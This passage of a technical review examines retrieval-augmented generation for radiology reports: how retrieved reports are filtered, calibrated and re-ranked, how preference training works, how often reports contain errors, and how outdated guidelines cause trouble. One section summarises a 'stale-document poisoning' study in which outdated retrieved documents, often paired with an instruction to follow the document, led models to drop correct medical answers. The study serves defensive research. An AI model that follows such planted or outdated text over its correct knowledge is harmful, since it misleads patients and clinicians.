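A more basic doubt is whether similarity predicts harm. In their experiment, Idoko and colleagues found that it did not predict which drafts would contain copied errors, and they concluded that a gate they had designed around the similarity score needed revision. The drop rule would also work poorly with BiomedCLIP's scores, which span a narrow range. If the closest report scores 0.944, the next one would have to score below 0.854 to trigger a cut at γ = 0.1, and two X-rays picked at random already score about 0.83. A much smaller γ would cut the list at differences that may be meaningless.

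This doesn't refute the rule, because Idoko and colleagues compared scores between patients, while the rule compares scores within one patient's list. The scores from MMed-RAG's retriever may also carry more information than BiomedCLIP's, since on radiology data it ranked the image's own report first in 45.6% of searches, against 15.7% for BiomedCLIP.

Xia and colleagues measured only the final output. On IU X-Ray, the rule raised the average of three accuracy measures for yes-or-no questions from 77.1 to 79.6. For reports, it raised the average of three word-overlap metrics from 13.2 to 17.9. They did not test directly whether the discarded reports contain more findings that the patient lacks than the kept ones do, and keeping a well-chosen fixed number of reports might have worked as well.

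### Calibrating the threshold

A developer can also set a similarity threshold from labelled examples, as Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues (2025) did with news text in *Principled Context Engineering for RAG*. They collected passages known to be relevant to a query and chose the threshold that would keep a target share of them, such as 90%. A new relevant passage then has at least a 90% chance of passing, provided it is exchangeable with those passages, which roughly means that it comes from the same source in the same way.

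The calibrated thresholds met their targets. A fixed cosine threshold of 0.50 kept 76% of the relevant passages on average, but this share varied between queries, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With a target of 95%, calibration removed 22% of the text and raised the factual quality of the answers from 0.69 to 0.72.

But this method only limits how much relevant text is lost. A threshold that let everything through, including harmful text, would still satisfy the guarantee.

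### RULE's control of factual risk

An earlier system, *RULE* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), chose the number of reports by testing how often the model answered correctly with each number. The statistics come from *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), a general method for adjusting a trained model so that its error rate stays below a chosen limit.

The developer picks a maximum error rate α and a tolerance δ, the accepted probability that the procedure fails. The procedure then has four steps:

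1. List some candidate values of k.
2. For each k, run the model on *n* calibration questions with known answers and record the share of wrong answers, *R*.
3. Calculate a p-value, an upper limit on the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were above α.
4. Accept each k whose p-value is at most δ divided by the number of candidates. This division, the Bonferroni correction, allows for the extra chances of a lucky result when testing several values.

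For *R* below α, the p-value is the smaller of two limits:

p = min( exp[ −n · h(R, α) ], e · P[ Bin(n, α) ≤ ⌈nR⌉ ] )

where h(a, b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

The function *h* measures how far the observed error rate lies from the limit. The second part uses *e* (about 2.72) times the probability of at most *nR* errors in *n* independent questions, each with probability α of error.

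Suppose α is 20%, δ is 10%, and there are five candidates, so the p-value must be 0.02 or lower for a candidate to pass. With three reports, the model gets 75 of 500 questions wrong (15%). The p-value is about 0.007, so k = 3 passes. With ten reports, it gets 85 wrong (17%). The p-value is about 0.14, so k = 10 fails even though 17% is below the 20% limit, because a system with a true error rate of 20% could easily do this well by luck.

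The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted k has a true error rate of at most α. If no k passes, it selects none. A developer can include k = 0 among the candidates to check whether the model should use retrieval at all.

That check would have been useful on MIMIC-CXR, where ordinary retrieval lowered the accuracy of LLaVA-Med, the medical model in these experiments, from 75.8% to 67.4%. Calibrating k raised it to 76.5%, barely above the result without retrieval. Xia and colleagues blame the length of the reports, which they think confuses the model. Calibration helped far more on Harvard-FairVLMed, a collection of retinal images with clinical text, where it raised accuracy from 66.2% to 80.6%.

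### When the guarantee fails

The calculation assumes the calibration questions are drawn independently from the population the system will serve. RULE's questions are probably not independent. GPT-4 wrote them from reports, and the test sets have four to six questions per image. If the calibration sets are similar, several questions share an image and the same retrieved reports, so their errors tend to occur together. In the extreme case, where the answers about an image are either all right or all wrong, 500 questions on 100 images are equivalent to only 100 independent questions, and the p-value for k = 3 rises from 0.007 to 0.35. Calibrating with one question per patient would avoid this.

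New patients can also differ from the calibration patients. *MMed-RAG* and *RULE* both retrieve reports from the training part of the same collection as the test images, but a hospital might have different scanners, sicker patients or longer reports. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that related guarantees fail when the images or the mix of diagnoses changes.

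Adhikary, Chabi and Mastmeyer (2026), in *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation*, measured such a failure in a program that outlines organs on CT. They calibrated it to miss no more than 10% of each organ on average, and it met this limit on new scans from the same collection. On a second collection, from a different group of patients, it exceeded the limit for 7 of 12 organs. The share of the duodenum it missed rose from 6.3% to 29.7%.

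Recalibrating on local scans fixed the problem for six organs and took 30 to 40 scans with RULE's formula or 25 with a newer one. RULE itself would probably need hundreds of local questions, because its error rates are much closer to any useful limit.

The guarantee covers one fixed system. If developers retrain the generator, replace the encoder or add many reports to the database, the error rate at a given k can change, and they have to calibrate again.

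Even when all the assumptions hold, the guarantee applies only to the average. If 10% of the questions are about pneumothorax and the error limit is 20%, the model could get every one of them wrong and still stay within the limit. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) works through the same problem for a program that decides which lung cancer patients need no human review. The event it should predict occurred in 22.8% of the patients, so an overall guarantee of 90% ensures only 56% for the patients who have the event (1 − 0.10/0.228 = 0.56).

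RULE also controls errors on yes-or-no questions, not in reports. Its statistical method would work for reports with a loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of a draft's findings that the patient doesn't have. But retrieving the same number of reports (k) for every patient would still not identify which of the reports retrieved for a particular patient is wrong.

### Re-ranking and causal filtering

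Another approach reorders the retrieved reports so that their ranking does not depend on similarity alone. *Making Medical Vision-Language Models Think Causally Across Modalities* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents MCRAG, which does this with the help of a causal graph. The graph links image features to findings and findings to diagnoses, for example an opacity on the X-ray to pneumonia. A model that accepts images proposes the links from paired images and reports, and people remove those that lack clinical or statistical support.

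For each retrieved report, the program calculates

score = (1 − w) · log[ p(findings | image) · p(diagnosis | findings) ] + w · similarity

where *w* sets the weight of similarity. Suppose *w* is 0.5. Report A has a similarity score of 0.95, but the image gives its findings a probability of only 0.2. Report B has a similarity score of 0.90 and findings with a probability of 0.7. In both, the diagnosis has a probability of 0.5 given the findings. Report A scores −0.68 and report B −0.07, so B moves ahead.

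The first probability, a prediction of the patient's findings from the image, strongly affects the ranking. MCRAG therefore resembles a gate that checks whether a report's labels agree with the patient's. It also has the same weakness, since if the model misses a faint effusion, reports that mention one will rank lower. As written, the formula also seems to favour reports with few findings, because each additional finding can only lower the combined probability.

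Yang and colleagues tested the parts of MCRAG on questions about MIMIC-CXR images, running each version three times. The last column gives BLEU scores for reports.

| Version | Accuracy | F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, 10 reports | 84.91 | 89.37 | 25.81 |
| 5 reports | 84.10 | 87.40 | 25.00 |
| 20 reports | 84.60 | 88.00 | 25.60 |
| Without re-ranking | 83.78 | 87.20 | 24.61 |
| Without filtering | 82.15 | 85.40 | 23.20 |
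| Without causal links | 81.26 | 86.71 | 23.58 |
| Without manual pruning | 80.34 | 85.42 | 22.47 |

Retrieving ten reports worked better than retrieving five or twenty. Yang and colleagues explain that five reports leave out useful evidence and twenty add noise. The accuracy gap between ten and twenty is only 0.31 points, similar to the variation between runs (standard deviations of 0.22 and 0.27), though the gap in F1 is clearer. There is no reason to expect ten to be best elsewhere. LaB-RAG, for instance, did equally well with three, five or ten.

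Yang and colleagues write that the causal graph recovers part of the gain even without manual pruning, but in their table the unpruned graph does worse than no causal links at all. Much of the benefit therefore depends on people checking the graph. For the best version, they removed 70% of its branches, which is a lot of expert work to repeat for every new kind of scan.

*STRIVE* (2026) describes a simpler way to re-rank reports for chest X-rays. The program predicts the patient's findings and compares them with the 14 CheXpert labels of each stored report, giving rare findings more weight. If a finding appears in *n* of *N* stored reports, its weight is log((N + 1)/(n + 1)) + 1. In a database of 100,000 reports, a finding in 24,000 reports gets a weight of 2.4, and a finding in 2,000 reports gets 4.9. A stored report loses points if it has findings that the program did not predict for the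 patient.

The program passes the top three to the language model as examples of style only, and the prompt instructs the model to follow the patient's own predicted findings if they conflict with the examples. The experiment with false previous reports showed that such an instruction reduces copying but doesn't reliably stop it. Neither scoring formula accounts for a report's age.

### How often retrieved text overrides the image

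Filters leave some misleading reports in the prompt, so the generator also has to weigh the reports it receives. Xia and colleagues tested how well LLaVA-Med did this with yes-or-no questions about the retinal images in Harvard-FairVLMed.

In its first test, *MMed-RAG* replaced each image with a noisy, unrelated one that had a different correct answer. The model then got the original image's question wrong, as expected. When reports retrieved with the original image were added, the model gave the original image's correct answer in 55.08% of these cases. It no longer had that image, so it must have relied on the reports.

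This figure may overstate copying. A yes-or-no question has only two answers, so any switch away from the wrong one counts as a copy. Any extra text might cause some switches, and the test did not include unrelated reports for comparison.

The second test counted answers that were right without retrieval and wrong with it. Xia and colleagues report a rate of 43.31%. Their main text describes this as a share of the answers that were right without retrieval, but their appendix defines it as a share of all the wrong answers given with retrieval. The appendix is probably correct, because *RULE* uses the same definition for its own figures of 47% to 59%.

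In *RULE*, 32.65% of the answers on MIMIC-CXR were wrong with ordinary retrieval, and 58.69% of those had been right without it. If both figures come from the same test, retrieval turned about a quarter of the right answers wrong (19% of all answers). It also corrected about 44% of the wrong answers, but there were far fewer of these to begin with, so accuracy fell.

Other models had similar problems. GPT-4o copied much less, with 12.54% on the first test, but 24.80% of its errors still came from retrieval.

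### Training with three kinds of pairs

RULE and MMed-RAG both use direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and dispreferred answers. RULE uses only examples where retrieval turned a right answer into a wrong one. MMed-RAG uses three kinds of pairs, which come from running the model on each training question under different conditions.

**Using the image.** The program looks for questions that the model answers correctly with the same retrieved text, whether it is given the real image or a noisy, unrelated one. It makes the noisy image by taking the image least similar to the real one and adding so much noise that almost nothing remains. It labels the correct answer with the real image as preferred and the same answer with the noisy image as dispreferred. For example, "yes, there is a pacemaker" is a good answer when the X-ray shows one, but not when the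 model had only noise for an image and took the answer from a report.

**Using helpful text.** In these training examples, the model answers correctly with retrieval and incorrectly without it. The model is trained to prefer the correct answer to the one it gave from the image alone.

**Ignoring misleading text.** This training uses cases where the model is right without retrieval but wrong with it. If the model correctly finds no pacemaker in the breathless woman's X-ray but reports one after receiving another patient's report, training teaches it to prefer "no" to "yes".

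Write *y*₊ for the preferred answer and *x*₊ for the input that goes with it, and *y*₋ and *x*₋ for the dispreferred answer and its input. The loss, averaged over all pairs, is

L = −log σ( β · log[ π(y₊ | x₊) / π₀(y₊ | x₊) ] − β · log[ π(y₋ | x₋) / π₀(y₋ | x₋) ] )

- π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability from a fixed copy made before this training.
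- The first logarithm is positive if training has made the preferred answer more likely, and the second is negative if it has made the dispreferred answer less likely.
- β sets how strongly these changes count.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

In the first kind of pair, *y*₊ and *y*₋ are the same answer, and *x*₋ contains the noisy image. In the other two kinds, the answers differ and the image stays the same.

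At the start, π equals π₀, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. Suppose β is 1 and the model initially gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 with either image. Training raises this to 0.8 for the real X-ray and lowers it to 0.3 for the noisy one. The difference between the logarithms is then 0.29 − (−0.69) = 0.98, and the loss falls to 0.32.

Xia and colleagues also prove, under certain assumptions, that training on the first kind of pair makes the image more influential if it had little influence before, but the model may still misinterpret the image. The training on noisy images is also odd, because the sensible answer would be that the image is unreadable, but making "yes" less likely on a yes-or-no question mostly makes "no" more likely.

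After training, the rate on the noisy-image test fell from 55.08% to 28.19%, and the share of errors caused by retrieval fell from 43.31% to 8.38%. Since the trained system got about 12% of the questions wrong, retrieval caused errors in about 1% of all answers.

The next table shows what each kind of pair contributed on IU X-Ray, using the same averaged scores as for the drop rule. The trained versions apparently all used retrieval, so the first row is the best baseline.

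| Training pairs | Questions | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| None, with retrieval and the drop rule | 79.56 | 17.92 |
| Using the image | 80.19 | 19.38 |
| Using helpful text | 80.27 | 20.16 |
| Ignoring misleading text | 81.30 | 19.43 |
| Image and helpful text | 82.58 | 22.74 |
| Image and misleading text | 82.96 | 24.50 |
| Helpful and misleading text | 83.61 | 25.77 |
| All three | 85.58 | 29.69 |

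Each kind of pair helped only slightly by itself, and all three together added about 6 points on questions. Xia and colleagues write that the best combination of two was the image pairs with the misleading-text pairs, but in their table the two kinds about retrieved text did better together, both here and on the retinal images.

The preferred answer is always the correct one, so some of the gain may come from extra practice on questions of this type. Ordinary training on the same questions and answers would have been a useful comparison. For RADAR, extra training without retrieved text helped about as much as retrieval did.

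### Gains on questions and on reports

All three systems build on LLaVA-Med. The table gives the percentage of yes-or-no questions answered correctly.

| System | IU X-Ray | MIMIC-CXR | Harvard-FairVLMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med, no retrieval | 75.47 | 75.79 | 63.03 |
| LLaVA-Med with beam search, no retrieval | 76.91 | 81.56 | 80.93 |
| RULE, preference training only | 84.07 | 80.14 | 84.81 |
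| RULE, with calibrated k | 87.84 | 83.92 | 87.12 |
| MMed-RAG | 89.54 | 83.57 | 87.94 |
| MCRAG | 90.12 | 84.91 | – |

Beam search, which considers several possible wordings and returns the most probable, needs no retrieval or training. It accounts for a large part of the apparent improvement on two of the datasets. On MIMIC-CXR, RULE is only 2.4 points ahead of beam search. The gain on IU X-Ray is more convincing. RULE's precision rose from 53% to 75% on that dataset while recall stayed at about 80%, so the model gave fewer false "yes" answers without missing more findings.

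MCRAG's lead over MMed-RAG is small, and Yang and colleagues took MMed-RAG's scores from its original paper. They also used a different image encoder, so the causal graph may not explain the difference.

For reports, all three studies measured only word overlap:

| System | BLEU, IU X-Ray | ROUGE-L, IU X-Ray | BLEU, MIMIC-CXR | ROUGE-L, MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med, no retrieval | 9.64 | 12.26 | 12.11 | 13.05 |
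| RULE | 27.53 | 23.16 | 18.61 | 15.96 |
| MMed-RAG | 31.38 | 25.59 | 23.25 | 12.34 |
| MCRAG | 35.02 | 28.47 | 25.81 | 15.05 |

BLEU here averages the matches for sequences of one to four words. On MIMIC-CXR, MMed-RAG nearly doubled LLaVA-Med's BLEU but slightly lowered its ROUGE-L. Neither metric measures whether the reports contained fewer false findings, and a generator could also score higher by copying more stock sentences from retrieved reports.

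The abstract of *MMed-RAG* gives an average improvement of 43.8% in "factual accuracy". This figure averages relative gains of 18.5% on questions and 69.1% on reports, but the gain on reports measures wording.

Training on questions may not carry over to reports. For a yes-or-no question, a program can easily check whether retrieval made an answer wrong. The published rule for choosing pairs requires the output to equal the correct answer, which a whole report almost never does. For radiology, MMed-RAG had 4,836 training pairs from questions but only 701 from reports. In *RULE*, Xia and colleagues also tried preference training with image descriptions instead of questions. Accuracy on the retinal questions was 67.5% with descriptions and 84.8% with questions. They suggest that the model trained on descriptions learned to move away from the retrieved text but not when to trust it.

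*Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation* (2026) adapts preference training to whole reports. A language model first removes differences in wording between the two reports in a pair, so they differ mainly in their clinical findings. Switching the image during training then reverses the preference, so the model can't succeed by learning that one report is always better.

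## Errors and outdated material in the database

Idoko and colleagues tested what happens when accurate reports reach the wrong patients. A stored report can also match the new patient well and be wrong or out of date itself, without anyone having tampered with it. This can happen in four ways, each of which needs a different repair. (An addendum is a note that a radiologist attaches to a finished report.)

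| Fault | Example | What is still usable |
|---|---|---|
| The report was wrong when the radiologist wrote it | "No pneumothorax", although the X-ray shows one | The image and the rest of the report |
| The radiologist corrected the report later | An addendum mentions the pneumothorax, but the database holds only the original | Everything, once the program joins the two texts |
| The classification or advice is out of date | The report recommends a scan that guidelines no longer advise | The findings |
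| The image is no longer typical | The X-ray comes from an old machine, or from before a new disease appeared | It depends on how much has changed |

Changing advice on lung nodules is an example of the third fault. In 2005 the Fleischner Society, an international society for chest imaging, recommended a follow-up CT after 12 months for a 5 mm solid nodule in a low-risk patient. Its 2017 revision recommends no routine follow-up for the same nodule. A 2012 report can therefore describe the nodule correctly but recommend a scan that is no longer routine.

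Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) give a newer example in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*. The 2026 guidelines of an American network of cancer centres put immediate radiotherapy or drug treatment first for one group of invasive thyroid cancers that surgeons cannot remove. This made routine whole-body radioactive iodine imaging obsolete for these patients, but older reports may still suggest it.

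The fourth fault affects much of the current research. Systems published in 2026 by Samanta and by Qi and colleagues retrieve reports from MIMIC-CXR, whose images date from 2011 to 2016. Those reports predate COVID-19, so for a patient with COVID-19 pneumonia the search can at best find reports of another kind of pneumonia.

### How often radiology reports are wrong

Estimates of error rates in radiology range from about 4% to nearly 40%, largely because researchers look for errors in different ways. The review *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites an average error rate of 3–5% in radiologists' daily work and 30% in retrospective studies. Hindsight can inflate retrospective figures. In a 1993 study listed in the review, radiologists re-read earlier mammograms of women later diagnosed with breast cancer. They saw signs of cancer in 41% of cases when they did not know the outcome and in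 75% when they did.

Tanno, Barrett and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models*, asked 16 radiologists to check chest X-ray reports written by a parametric model and by other radiologists, with two assessing each report. In the published version, *Collaboration between clinicians and vision–language models in radiology report generation* (2025), the human report contained a clinically significant error in 38.8% of the inpatient and outpatient cases. The model's report also contained one in 24.8% of cases, and only the human report did in 14.0%.

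An ordinary archive would probably have a lower error rate. These figures appear to describe the study's Indian sample, in which 200 of the 250 cases were abnormal, and there are fewer ways to make a mistake when reporting a normal X-ray. But a search for cases similar to a sick patient's should mostly return abnormal ones, so the higher rate may be closer to the error rate in the reports a generator receives.

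Pan, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *RadCLARE*, ran an automatic checker for wording errors over 571,264 finished reports from a hospital in Wuhan. It flagged 1.7% of X-ray reports, 4.3% of CT reports and 7.6% of MRI reports. Nearly all the errors were spelling mistakes, and only 0.06% of reports confused left and right.

These rates may be too low. Radiologists who checked 1,000 of the same hospital's reports by hand found 506 errors, and the checker detected 86% of those. Pan and colleagues describe the 1,000 reports as a random selection, but that many errors in a random selection is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 4.2%.

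### The chance of retrieving a faulty report

If each stored report has a probability *p* of containing an error, and the errors are independent, the probability that at least one of *k* retrieved reports contains an error is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Error rate per report | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (wording errors in X-ray reports) | 5% | 8% | 16% |
| 4% (daily practice) | 12% | 18% | 34% |
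| 30% (retrospective studies) | 66% | 83% | 97% |

Even at the everyday error rate, a system that retrieves five reports would give its generator at least one faulty report for almost one patient in five.

Many of these errors would do no harm. If a radiologist missed a rib fracture in another patient, that has little bearing on the report for a breathless woman with an effusion. An omission also gives the generator nothing false to copy, although several reports that omit the same finding may lead it to omit that finding too.

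That is most likely with faint findings, because radiologists tend to miss the same kinds of finding. The review also lists a 1981 study of earlier chest X-rays from patients who later proved to have lung cancer. In 40% of cases, the tumour was visible but the report did not mention it. If a new patient has a small tumour, a good image search may find these cases. If each retrieved report has a 40% chance of omitting the tumour, at least two of three would omit it 35% of the time.

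### Addenda and preliminary reports

Radiologists later correct some of their errors in addenda to the reports. Kaviani, Digumarthy and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of a Chest Radiography AI Algorithm*, searched 13 million reports from an American hospital group and found 3,167 chest X-ray reports with addenda, after removing duplicates. Most of the addenda dealt with communication problems, typing errors, wrong templates or missing sections. About 580 (18%) concerned the findings, or tubes and devices.

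Kaviani and colleagues studied 279 addenda in detail, all involving a missed finding or one reported on the wrong side. The largest group was 100 pneumothoraces, and every patient with a missed pneumothorax needed a chest tube. The researchers warn that counting addenda underestimates the number of errors, because most may never come to light.

If the program saves an addendum as a separate document, a search can return the original report, which says "No pneumothorax", without the correction. Joining the two texts isn't enough for a system that cuts reports into phrases, as RA-RRG does, because it could then store both "no pneumothorax" and "small right pneumothorax" for the same image. It is safer to index only a corrected version, with labels and a text embedding recomputed from it, and keep the original for the record.

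A hospital that copies reports into the database as soon as they appear could also store preliminary versions. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, consultants disagreed with 14.5% of 993 CT and MRI reports by trainees, and 5.6% had discrepancies serious enough to alter the patient's care. In *The Accuracy of On-Call CT Reporting in Teleradiology Networks*, 6% of 7,209 preliminary CT reports differed from the final version in a clinically important way.

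Many corrections to draft reports are small but reverse the meaning. Vosshenrich, Nesic and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining*, compared draft and final versions of 78,625 reports. The words that changed most often were "right", "left", "one" and "none". X-ray reports changed by 0.2 words on average, compared with 6.4 for CT, so the problem mainly affects CT and MRI databases. Accepting only signed reports would keep these draft errors out of the database.

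### Outdated documents can replace correct answers

A signed, accurate document can still become outdated. In *Stale-Document Poisoning* (September 2026), Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger tested whether such documents make a language model abandon answers it would otherwise get right. They collected 317 "knowledge reversals", cases in which an official source had changed or withdrawn earlier guidance. Of these, 87 were medical, 100 legal, 60 about software and 70 about the policies of online platforms. One medical reversal concerned the routine use of beta-blockers after a heart attack in patients whose hearts still pump normally.

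Each reversal came with a question, the current answer and the old answer. Ahmed and colleagues first asked the question without any document and kept only the items that the model answered correctly. They then added a one-sentence document that gave a year and the outdated recommendation, and counted how many answers became wrong.

They varied the heading and the instructions for two small models, using 53 medical questions for Llama and 51 for Qwen:

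| Prompt | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Qwen2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral heading, no instruction | 30% | 37% |
| Heading "most current", no instruction | 34% | 61% |
| Neutral heading, told to follow the document | 66% | 75% |
| Heading "most current", told to follow the document | 66% | 76% |

The instruction told the model to follow the document if it conflicted with the model's prior knowledge. With the neutral heading, adding this instruction made 19 more of each model's answers wrong and corrected none. Developers of retrieval systems often write such instructions to prevent hallucinations, so this condition is realistic. Ahmed and colleagues play down the effect of the "most current" heading, but without the instruction, that heading raised Qwen's rate from 37% to 61%.

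Larger models did no better. With the instruction, the 70-billion-parameter Llama abandoned 58 of 64 correct medical answers, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen abandoned 47 of 55. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, abandoned 74 of 83, probably under the same instruction, although the paper doesn't state this. On legal questions, GPT-5.5 abandoned only 12 of 46, so medicine seems especially vulnerable.

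When the retrieved document gave the current recommendation, each of the six open models tested gave the current answer to at least 86 of the 87 medical questions. The models could use retrieved text very well, but they also followed outdated recommendations.

Turning retrieval off would not solve the problem. Without documents, 12 models answered 61% to 90% of the 87 recent medical questions correctly, compared with 88% to 100% of 33 questions about changes that were years old. The two sets may differ in difficulty, which could explain some of the gap. Still, models evidently need help with recent changes, which retrieval can provide if the documents are current.

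### Dates and a stated end of validity

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether a model can use dates to identify an outdated document. They took 50 cases in which advice was reversed and an official source showed when the old advice stopped applying. The model received the same old document twice, once with a question dated before the change and once with a question dated after it. A perfect model would give the old answer to the first question and the new answer to the second.

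The score is the rate of old answers before the change minus the rate after it. For example, a model that gave the old answer to 45 of 50 questions before the change (0.90) and to 39 of 50 after it (0.78) would score 0.12. A perfect model would score 1.

| Model | Dates only | End of validity stated in a sentence | End of validity stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
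| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Dates alone made little difference to any model. Once the prompt stated when the advice had stopped applying, the two large models switched almost perfectly, while the small ones improved only partly.

The poor results with dates alone are understandable, because a document's date does not show whether the advice has changed since. A document from 2015 may still be valid in 2026, and the model would need to have that information already. When the prompt states the date a document's validity ends, the model only has to compare two dates.

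A model can label a recommendation as outdated and still follow it. In a separate test, the small Llama model labelled all 87 outdated medical recommendations "superseded", although it also gave this label to 39 of the 87 current ones. When told to follow the outdated recommendations, it still got 35 of 53 questions wrong.

### What may differ in image reports

Ahmed and colleagues tested written questions, not image reports, so their percentages do not estimate how often a radiology draft would go wrong. Most sentences in a report describe findings, which do not become outdated. Outdated text is mainly a risk in recommendations, such as the ultrasound that GPT-4o suggested for a thyroid nodule in the Mayo Clinic study, and in classifications such as cancer stages.

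A generator that also sees the image may be no safer for those sentences, because an X-ray can't show that a guideline has changed, even though it can show that a patient has no pacemaker.

The test documents also contained official advice that bore directly on the question, whereas a similar case is about another patient, so a model might defer to it less. However, the word-for-word copying that Idoko and colleagues found could easily carry an old follow-up recommendation into a draft. A system that retrieves several reports may also get old and new advice together, which the main experiment did not test.

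### Contradictory abstracts

In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when retrieved sources disagree. For each of 1,476 medicines from the Australian drug regulator's website, they asked six standard questions, such as what the medicine is for and what side effects it has. They took the reference answers from the regulator's patient leaflets. Their program searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, and kept up to 20 abstracts per question, spread over 1975 to 2025.

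To find contradictions, the program compared sentences from different abstracts. If two sentences had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75, a classifier estimated the probability that they contradicted each other. The score for a pair of abstracts was the highest probability among its sentence pairs, and the score for a single abstract was the average of its pair scores with all the others.

Five language models then generated answers from five abstracts chosen in one of three ways. The "most similar" abstracts were chosen for relevance to the question, with some weight on variety and a recent publication date. The table shows ROUGE-1, which measures single-word overlap between the answers and the leaflets.

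| Model | Most similar | Least contradictory | Most contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B | 0.154 | 0.151 | 0.148 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.066 | 0.064 | 0.060 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.114 | 0.100 | 0.098 |
| Med-LLaMA3 8B | 0.156 | 0.137 | 0.134 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.163 | 0.140 | 0.131 |
| Average | 0.131 | 0.118 | 0.114 |

Javadi and colleagues report that contradictory abstracts lowered ROUGE-1 by an average of 18.2%, but their table shows a drop of about 12% from the first column to the last. About three-quarters of that drop also occurs with the least contradictory abstracts, so most of the loss seems to come from using less relevant abstracts rather than from contradiction.

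The scores are also very low throughout, and because they measure wording, a cautious reply would have scored badly too. The models were instructed to reply "Insufficient evidence" when the abstracts did not answer the question. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that contradictions make answers less accurate.

Keeping only recent papers would evidently not remove disagreement, because contradictions were more common among newer abstracts. Since about 2010, roughly half or more of the abstracts in each five-year period had a contradiction score above 0.6. Abstract length could explain part of the trend, because the score is the highest among many sentence pairs and longer abstracts may therefore score higher.

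A filter for contradictions would work better on guidelines than on similar cases. If two guidelines disagree about the same patient, one may be outdated, but when one patient's report mentions an effusion and another's does not, both can be correct.

### Knowing which advice applied when

An old report may need to be read by the standards of its time, because a term such as a cancer stage from 2012 may mean something different under the current system. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, tested whether models can identify which advice applied in which year. They wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about differences between successive guidelines from the same organisations. Each question offered the current recommendation, the old one, two wrong alternatives and "I don't know".

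The models were only 25% to 54% as accurate on questions about recommendations from an earlier guideline as on questions about current ones. They also did worse on newer guidelines than on older ones that were still current. This decline was gradual, with no sudden drop at the date a model's training data ended.

Guan and colleagues then asked five models whether they agreed with a recommendation as of each year from 2000 to 2026. A model should accept the old recommendation until the guideline changed and the new one afterwards. GPT-5 did this for only 3.6% of the recommendations tested, GPT-4.1 for 1.8%, and the three smaller models for none. GPT-5's answers fluctuated without a clear pattern in 78% of cases.

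Searching for guidelines helped in some setups but not in others. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two agents that could search the literature.

| Model and search agent | Current guideline | Earlier guideline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no search | 78.1 | 27.4 |
| GPT-4.1 with ToolUniverse | 76.9 | 30.9 |
| GPT-4.1 with Biomni | 79.2 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5, no search | 79.7 | 37.7 |
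| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | 85.3 | 51.9 |
| GPT-5 with Biomni | 76.6 | 43.6 |

Guan and colleagues examined one failure in which the agent found the right guideline but still answered wrongly, apparently because a web search had added conflicting documents. This test also used questions without images. The failure suggests that a report generator should not have to infer what an old classification meant. The database could store the classification's name and year with the case, or a radiologist could convert the case to the current system.

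### Ranking documents by date

Many retrieval programs could take age into account with a small change to the ranking. Ahmed and colleagues tested a formula that combines similarity and date:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text explicitly mentions a replacement

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest document in the database to 1 for the newest. Suppose the documents date from 2006 to 2026. A document from 2012 with a similarity of 0.80 has a recency of 0.30 and scores 0.55. One from 2026 with a similarity of 0.70 scores 0.85, so it ranks higher.

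For each question, the database held one current and two outdated documents. With correct dates, the new ranking reduced the share of correct answers that became wrong:

| Field and model | Ordinary ranking | Ranking with dates |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, Qwen2.5 (7B) | 60.9% | 56.3% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1% | 52.9% |
| Law, Qwen2.5 (7B) | 64.0% | 54.0% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 61.0% |

The reductions range from 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, and the smallest could be due to chance. In every case, more than half of the answers still became wrong.

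The method also depends on accurate dates. When the documents had no dates, results ranged from 4.0 points better to about 1 point worse, and none of the changes was statistically significant. With incorrect dates, the program never selected the current document, which was worse than ignoring dates. Dates could become incorrect if a hospital moves its archive to a new system and the database records the transfer date as each report's date. In the example above, the document from 2012 would then count as new and score 0.90, ahead of the current one.

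Ranking by date can also push the most similar case down the list. The best match for a rare disease may be 15 years old, and its description of the image may still be accurate. It would make more sense to rank cases by similarity and use the date only to judge their recommendations. Researchers can't easily test either approach on MIMIC-CXR, because the public release hides the real dates and they can't tell which of two patients had the earlier X-ray.

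### Recording validity and withdrawing entries

The large models succeeded when a document's end of validity was stated, which suggests storing that information in the database. A guideline's entry could include the date it took effect, the date it stopped applying and a link to its replacement. Someone has to supply these dates, usually years after the original document was added.

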